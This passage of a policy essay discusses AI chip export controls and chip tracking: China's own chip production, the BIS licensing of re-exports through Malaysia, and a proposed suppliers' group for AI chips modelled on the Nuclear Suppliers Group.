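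At present few importers have that choice, because Huawei's output in 2026 will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. China already has it. Bessent said in November that there had been a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200 while it built its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind. Trump said that if America refused to sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". An offer of older American chips is therefore unlikely to persuade China to let its own chips be counted. It would need something else in return, such as a reliable count of American chips.

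Importing states must also believe that cooperating will get them chips. Malaysia had required its own permits for re-exporting chips for 16 months when BIS imposed a licence requirement on shipments there in November 2026. BIS may have had good reasons, since a permit system doesn't show who rents the chips, but other governments may conclude that they gain little by policing re-exports. On 20 November, according to KJZZ, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he did this, importing states would lose the data centres whose owners can most easily satisfy BIS, because those owners are American.

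Suppliers could make the bargain last longer by agreeing to impose the same conditions on buyers. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to stop buyers from choosing the seller with the weakest safeguards. China did not join until 2004. A similar group for AI chips would need China much sooner, before Huawei can make enough chips to supply buyers who want to avoid tracking.
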